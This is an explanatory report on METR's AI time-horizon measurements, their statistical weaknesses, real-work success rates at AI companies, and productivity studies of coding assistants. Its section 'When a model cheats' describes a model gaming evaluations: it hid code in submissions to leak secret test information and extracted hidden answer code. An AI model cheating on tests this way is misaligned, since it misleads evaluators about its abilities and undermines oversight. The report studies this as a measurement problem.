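METR derives its 80% horizon from the same curve as its 50% horizon, rather than measuring it separately. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This complicates Marcus's argument that METR's suite is far from exhausted if one requires 80% or 95% success, though a stricter standard is closer to what most employers need. METR recommends a more flexible curve for anyone who has enough tasks to fit one.

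Errors in the human times also inflate the best models' horizons. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, just as the top score in a class test usually includes some luck. METR's rough adjustment for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The table shows how METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon depends on these choices.

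| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected fit | 12 h |
| Corrected fit, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Corrected fit, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected fit, without public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected fit, without public tasks and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Every figure lies within METR's published interval, but all the alternatives to the corrected fit are below 12 hours. The interval is therefore a better summary than the central estimate, and the true value is more likely to be in the lower part of the interval than the 12-hour figure implies. Even with the lowest figure, growth since GPT-4 has been rapid.

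### When a model cheats

Reward hacking made little difference to METR's original results, but by mid-2026 it could determine a model's measured result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

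METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts. The two higher figures are far longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating affects the horizon. Suppose an agent attempts many 16-hour tasks, completes 45% of them honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 45% if METR counts cheating as failure, 56% if it leaves those attempts out and 65% if it counts them as successes. With a slope of 0.5, between those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the horizons are about 12, 23 and 38 hours. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of 20 percentage points in the success rate can triple the horizon.

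Each of the three methods can bias the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it did not do, and leaving it out removes the tasks on which cheating was easiest. METR adds that the test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Outsiders also have limited means to check the result, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary.

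Cheating can distort the trend as well as a single result. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, growth will look too fast when METR misses some of the cheating, and may look too slow when METR catches all of it and counts it as failure.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject the time people take as a measure of difficulty. Counting the words in a long passage takes a person much longer than counting those in a short one, but an ordinary computer program does both almost without error. They argue that someone could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would succeed at half of each. Its four-minute horizon would then be a result of which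 tasks METR happened to choose.

They are right that a horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks. METR itself has found far shorter horizons for work that depends on vision, as has Naam for research work inside AI companies. Within METR's own software tasks, though, the time a task takes a human is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this, with one important exception, when they re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in October 2026.

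Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty rises with human time by fitting a flexible curve, called a spline, to the data, rather than assuming that every doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore typically not much harder for a model than one that takes five.

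Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty within this range and one unit outside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or about 3.3 doublings, so they take up the same height on METR's chart. But the first adds about 0.7 units of difficulty and the second adds 3.3, so on these invented numbers the second requires five times as much improvement in the model.

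The flat range matters most for models of the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their method also predicted results better on tasks left out of the calculation.

The re-analysis does not undermine the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. They also scored each model's ability without converting the score into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption averages over the flat range, so its chart tracks general ability on these tasks well even where the number of minutes is wrong. This partly answers Marcus and Davis, because the pattern of progress does not depend on every figure in minutes being accurate.

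The problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If 400-hour tasks were only slightly harder for models than 40-hour ones, a small improvement could move the horizon from 40 hours to 400, and progress would look explosive. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply, the trend line would flatten even while models kept improving.

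### Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

METR's formula describes how success falls with task length, but not why. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks.

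The explanation matters most for tasks much longer than the horizon. With GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, a constant failure rate implies that the model would complete about 9% of eight-hour tasks, while METR's formula gives 26%. Both give 50% at the horizon by design, so a company that considered only the horizon could not tell which success rate to expect on longer tasks.

Later analyses fitted more flexible curves and found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. In February 2026, Ord concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it has already finished the hardest part.

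*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because the same curve can arise if tasks differ in difficulty and the failure rate within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The table shows the agent's overall success rate at each task length and the share of its successes it loses with each additional hour.

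| Human time | Success rate | Loss from the previous hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 47% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 12% |

The failure rate seems to fall from 28% an hour to 12%, but the rate on any given task doesn't fall as the agent works on it. Once tasks are a few hours long, the agent fails most of the hard ones, so its remaining successes increasingly come from easy ones. Demographers have known since the 1970s that a population's death rate can fall in the same way, merely because its frailest members die.

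According to Zhao, if a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its METR curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve doesn't show which of the three applies. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three would produce the same curve.

Running an agent several times on the same task helps show whether its success depends on the task or varies by chance between attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its attempts on two-hour tasks. Two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if each had an independent 50% chance, but 50% of the time if the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others. METR's data show strong differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all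 had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent.

Zhao estimated how the failure rate changes during a task, using METR's data from repeated attempts, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any model. For the five best models in METR's original data, the results suggest that the rate rises, as one would expect if an agent's early mistakes cause later ones. The evidence from the January 2026 suite is less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results no longer showed a rising rate for any of the ten best models.

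These results also depend on assumptions that researchers cannot verify with METR's data. For example, attempts at the same task may fail together because of a shared technical fault. A rate that seems to rise could also mean that tasks get harder for models faster than they get longer for humans. Researchers would need to test agents on several lengths of the same task to separate these explanations.

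The answer would affect how a company uses an agent. If errors build up during a task, the accounting software firm could have a programmer check the agent's work halfway through. If certain tasks are beyond the agent, the check would only reveal the failure sooner, and the firm would gain more from learning to recognise those tasks in advance.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Even if the measured horizons are accurate, it is uncertain which curve future models will follow. An S-curve looks exponential at first, reaches its fastest growth at an inflection point and then levels off. Ge and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to the growth in task length and placed its inflection in 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth is already over.

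A standard symmetrical S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so task length could at most double after 2025. The record at the end of that year was 5 hours 20 minutes, which would put the ceiling just under 11 hours. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its interval, the ceiling would be about 24 hours.

Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours is slightly above the lower ceiling, but its interval begins at 5 hours, so it did not show that the ceiling had been passed. Faisal reports a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which is well above both ceilings. For the true figure to be 11 hours, METR's estimates of how long people take on the relevant tasks would have to be almost four times too high on average, not just for a few tasks.

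An S-curve in the logarithm of task length is harder to rule out. An inflection in 2025 would then mean only that doublings became less frequent afterwards. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate of the doubling time is too uncertain to rule out such a slowdown.

METR prefers an exponential trend line partly because it fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where an S-curve would level off.

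A simple S-curve supports the second point. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a five-hour horizon, growth would be only 5% slower than at the start if the ceiling were 100 hours, and 0.5% slower if it were 1,000 hours. METR's intervals are far too wide to reveal either difference.

This argument also limits what METR can claim, because past growth would look exponential even if a ceiling were only a few doublings away. Forecasting therefore requires some explanation of what drives the growth. Marcus objects that METR's chart does not provide one, and he attributes much of the recent improvement to added tools, such as programs that run and check code, more than to larger models. During its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12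 months, according to Infobae. But METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion.

Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI system that could do any intellectual work would have no upper limit on its task length, so some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. METR's note on limitations says there is little data on how quickly this would happen. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this one assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

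The scale also becomes harder to interpret as horizons grow. Most human projects that last months require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Anyone who extends the trend line to a three-year horizon has to decide whether that means an agent could finish a three-year project alone, or only with the regular feedback a manager gives an employee. METR says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks behind its published horizons involves an extended exchange with a person.

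## Do models do as well on real work as on test tasks?

Real work rarely comes with the complete instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Suppose a customer asks the accounting software firm to make its program "handle refunds properly". The programmer knows from a conversation last year that this customer closes its books on the 25th of each month, but nobody wrote that down. She has to ask whether "properly" means issuing a negative invoice or correcting the old one, and the sales manager may want a version that suits other customers too. An agent that fails a METR task harms nobody, but a mistake here could put wrong tax figures in hundreds of companies' accounts.

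An agent could learn some of this by asking questions or searching old messages, but only if it recognised that something was missing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but a benchmark with complete instructions would not reveal such a weakness.

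### How messy are the test tasks?

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much their tasks differed from real work. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as surroundings that change while the agent works or mistakes it cannot undo, and counted how many each of the longer tasks had. The average was 3.2, and no task had more than eight.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. If the same holds for real work, models will reach each level of performance later on messy tasks but improve at about the same rate. This can't be confirmed from the study, because it included no tasks from the upper half of the messiness scale.

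Researchers also don't know exactly which features make a task hard for an agent. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, tested explanations like the common view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks on various properties, and the simple, measurable ones were poor predictors of how hard the tasks were for agents. A firm therefore can't reliably tell from a job description whether an agent will succeed, and has to try the agent on its own work.

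### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

*Automatic scoring* checks only what a computer can test, such as whether a program gives the right output. In *holistic scoring*, a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares both methods on 18 real requests from two large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The requests had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each.

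An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same requests. METR then ran the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. But when METR's staff read 15 of its code changes, they judged none ready to add to the project. The table lists the problems they found.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
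|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed the automatic tests had nearly as many problems with tests, documentation and formatting as those that failed. Four changes are too few for precise comparisons, but the pattern makes sense because the automatic tests did not check for these problems.

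A change that isn't ready can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair an average change, and 26 minutes to repair one that had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken about 78 minutes to do the whole job themselves. If explaining the request and reading the agent's code takes another half hour, the maintainer saves 22 minutes on a change that passed, but only six on an average one. METR's own staff, not the maintainers, estimated the repair times, and METR calls them very rough.

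The result also depends on the projects and the model. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards, while a small firm might accept code with little documentation. METR used simple agent software and a model that is now almost two years old, so the zero is weak evidence about current agents.

In a later METR study, published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The acceptance rate is far above the earlier study's zero, but the two studies used different projects and reviewers, so the difference does not measure progress.

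Whether the gap closes depends partly on how developers train their models. Documentation and readability are hard to check with a program, so reinforcement learning has rewarded them less directly than correct output. METR suggests that another language model might judge these qualities and provide the reward, but this would work only if the judging model could tell good work from work that merely looks good.

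### Work that requires judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes open-ended tasks from AI research, two of which test judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America. If models are poor judges of arguments, their grades are also an unreliable reward for training other models to argue well.

The other is the evaluation design task, in which METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

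These statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar without being worth using. For example, a competent plan for a test that METR already has might earn an acceptable score but be useless. In that case, models improved markedly within a year at work that isn't checked automatically, but had not yet produced an evaluation that METR's staff wanted.

Other research tasks are hard to test because each attempt is expensive. For these, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person above it.

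The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, which would cost roughly $2,500.

Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the best agents were good value only for small improvements. The cost of human work is very uncertain, though, and newer models may do better. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a limited-budget version of the same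 contest in September.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could devise a new training method that brought as large an improvement as a recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version of the test uses only one paper, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a published breakthrough on demand.

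### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how agents do on real work because their own staff use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports success rates for tasks that OpenAI researchers had given to coding agents. The table shows how often the agents completed them without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
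|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but the agents still failed most of these tasks. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The failures are consistent with that announcement, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

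Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The next table combines broad categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* with narrower ones from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
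| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents did well at watching a process and reporting on it, but badly at building complicated systems that other software depends on. This matters for the time horizon, which treats two tasks as equally hard if they take a person the same time.

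Because of these differences, the overall success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. If staff gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and coding tasks from the last row, the average would be 52%. If four fifths of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 68% with the same agents. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rise since March could therefore overstate the agents' improvement if people learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, or understate it if they began to hand over harder ones.

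A failed attempt also sets the company back less than one might expect from the success rates. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT. Someone with four agents can discard the failures if she recognises them quickly. But TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, in which case running more agents also means more checking.

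OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. These are the researchers' own accounts, and they may overrate their share of the work.

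Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it shows how agents perform but not how quickly they improve.

### Are the benchmarks off by a factor of 30 or more?

Naam used these data to estimate 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they select clear-cut tasks, and that the same error affects forecasts of rapid self-improvement.

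He based the benchmark side of his comparison on capability index scores, not measured horizons. The longest measured 80% horizon he mentions is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Mythos is older, though, than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while the companies' tasks come from specialists. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference, which is within METR's range of five to 18 times. He notes that his gaps are larger than that. The table shows how much of each gap would remain after adjusting for this difference.

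| Newcomers' time compared with specialists' | Gap left at OpenAI | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| 5 times as long | 6.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 10 times as long | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times as long | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

Familiarity with the project could therefore explain most of the gap, but how much to adjust for it is uncertain. Results from METR's 18 open-source requests suggest that the right adjustment is sometimes small. If newcomers had needed five times as long as the maintainers, the average request would have counted as a 6.5-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so if its success rate fell as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, it should have passed only about 18% of the requests. It passed 38%, close to what METR's formula predicts without any adjustment. However, 18 requests are weak evidence, and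 the projects' good documentation may have helped the agent.

Ambiguous requests can make an 80% horizon much shorter. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes. If one request in ten was so unclear, or relied on such faulty tools, that nobody could have completed it, leaving those requests out raises the 80% horizon to about 26 minutes.

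Naam adjusted his 16-minute figure for such requests, but the rough calculation reaches the same figure without that adjustment, so the match is partly a coincidence. He says his conclusions change little under other assumptions. Both figures also rely on a curve to estimate results for tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks in the published rates.

Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the rough calculation gives OpenAI's agents a horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's suite reportedly gives GPT-6 Astra about 40 hours. The second horizon is 18 times as long as the first, and adjusting for specialists' time would reduce that ratio to between one and four.

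Naam's argument about growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. A fixed difference between specialists and newcomers cannot explain the slower growth, because it would leave the doubling time unchanged.

The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time on its own tasks is 3.6 months, with an interval that extends to 4.9 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about a third between March and October.

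So agents quickly became able to do longer tasks some of the time, while the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed. The remaining failures on short tasks may come from unclear goals, missing context and faulty tools, which better programming skills would do little to fix. The pattern could also result from a change in what researchers delegated. Explaining a ten-minute job takes time, so they may do the easy ones themselves and delegate the awkward ones.

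A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at the November pace. If dependable performance on real work improves as fast as benchmark performance, it will stay that far behind. If it improves much more slowly, the delay will grow every month. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to show which is happening, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark's growth rate as the growth rate of useful work.

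### How do models do outside software?

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across fields using other groups' benchmarks and rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people. Horizons for written science questions were similar to those for programming and mathematics, and in most of these fields they doubled every two to six months. Visual computer work again had far shorter horizons, and self-driving improved much more slowly than the other fields.

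These figures cover models from before GPT-5 and are now mainly of historical interest. Horizons probably still vary widely between fields, since METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If they differed by three orders of magnitude, an agent with a 40-hour horizon on one kind of work would have a horizon of about two and a half minutes on another.

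OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to cover a much larger part of the economy. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, which includes legal briefs, nursing care plans and engineering designs. Other people from the same occupation compare a model's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be as good or better.

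A model whose work was as good as a professional's would win or tie at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 came close when OpenAI introduced the test, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz lists a second, internal version of the test among the charts that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, so scores for the newest models may not be comparable with these.

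The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI got a very different result in the same year. Their Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancers more than about 11 hours. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, made by Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer agents have very likely improved on that.

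Within about a month, GDPval showed AI nearly level with professionals and the Remote Labor Index showed it failing almost every time. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, and many require images, sound or three-dimensional models, which agents handle less well than text. The client also needs a complete set of working files, so one corrupt file can spoil a good design. A GDPval task usually requires a single document, and a grader can prefer the model's version even if neither is quite ready to use.

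GDPval also gives the model its instructions and reference files at the start, and the model completes the task without talking to the client. The professional who wrote the task had already worked out what the client needed and which files mattered. At the accounting software firm, an agent might write an excellent specification for the refund feature, but the programmer would still have to question the customer first.

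## Has AI raised output, revenue or unemployment so far?

Tests of agents working alone may understate what AI adds in a workplace, where a programmer can question the customer, tell the agent what it has missed and correct its mistakes. They may also overstate it, because explaining a job to an agent and correcting its work can take longer than doing the job by hand. Researchers measure the effect by comparing how much people get done with and without AI.

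The answer depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and identified 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses about five of them, so two studies of the same people can reach different conclusions.

### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran on real programming work in early 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

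Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards. The developers also knew them very well, so AI had less to add. In earlier trials with small, artificial tasks, people finished 21% and 56% sooner with AI. The slowdown is now out of date, because several generations of models have followed. But the developers' mistaken belief still matters, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on users' own reports.

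METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, those ten took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Task times were also hard to record when developers ran several agents at once.

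A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it. She also has two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 10%. But the 67% figure would overstate the time saved if she would never have spent 20 hours on either long task without AI.

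METR thinks that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. A study could instead assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even fewer would volunteer.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Studies based on company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double accepted code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

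AI may not have caused the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which implies that a developer who made 44 changes in April would have made about 30 without it.

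Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter comparisons give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers made about 12% more changes when they first adopted AI and about twice as many after nine months. But productive people may use AI more because they have more work to do.

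The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of changes that fix faults grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for those that add features. He et al. cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

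The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced people worked on mature projects. A firm that mostly maintains old software may therefore gain much less than one building new software.

The extra code also made review harder, because the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. At the accounting software firm, where only two senior engineers can approve changes, such an increase would have produced a long queue. The company in the study shifted much of the reviewing to AI. The table shows the share of changes that received each kind of review.

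| Kind of review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But these data would not include a fault that customers discover a year later. The company also had many new projects and no limit on its AI budget, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

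### What gets lost between code and product

A code change is only one step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved bundle of related edits, and a *release* is a packaged version of the software.

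| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work on their own | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Changes proposed for review | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
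| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Someone who uses all three kinds of tool therefore makes 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The largest drop comes between lines of code and commits, partly because AI often writes longer code than a person would. Another large drop comes between proposed changes and releases, when people have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these human steps limit the gain. But the 30% figure may understate the increase in output, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

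The 180% also overstates the rise in total coding, because the least active developers gained most. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with agents that work alongside them, and the most active quarter made 62% more. The most active quarter produced more than three quarters of all commits before adoption. Weighting each group's gain by its earlier output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, compared with the average gain of 109%.

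People may also adopt a tool just as they become busier, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two tools that do not use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but people made 23% more commits after adopting Docker, a program for packaging software. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the gain from AI, but probably not most of it.

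Lines of code are an especially poor guide to output. Anthropic has reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. The share of code that AI writes can also mislead. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US but has raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%.

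Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total downloads or ratings for each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores.

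The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users. That is plausible, but the number of apps with at least ten ratings could still have risen. Their share fell from about 21% to 14%, so their number would have risen if the total number of new apps grew by more than half.

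The new apps may be poor, or users may lack the time to find and try them. Some of the gains may also be in software that companies write for themselves, which app stores leave out. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If the accounting software firm's customers did this, its sales would fall even though the customers had gained useful software.

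### Do better models bring more finished work?

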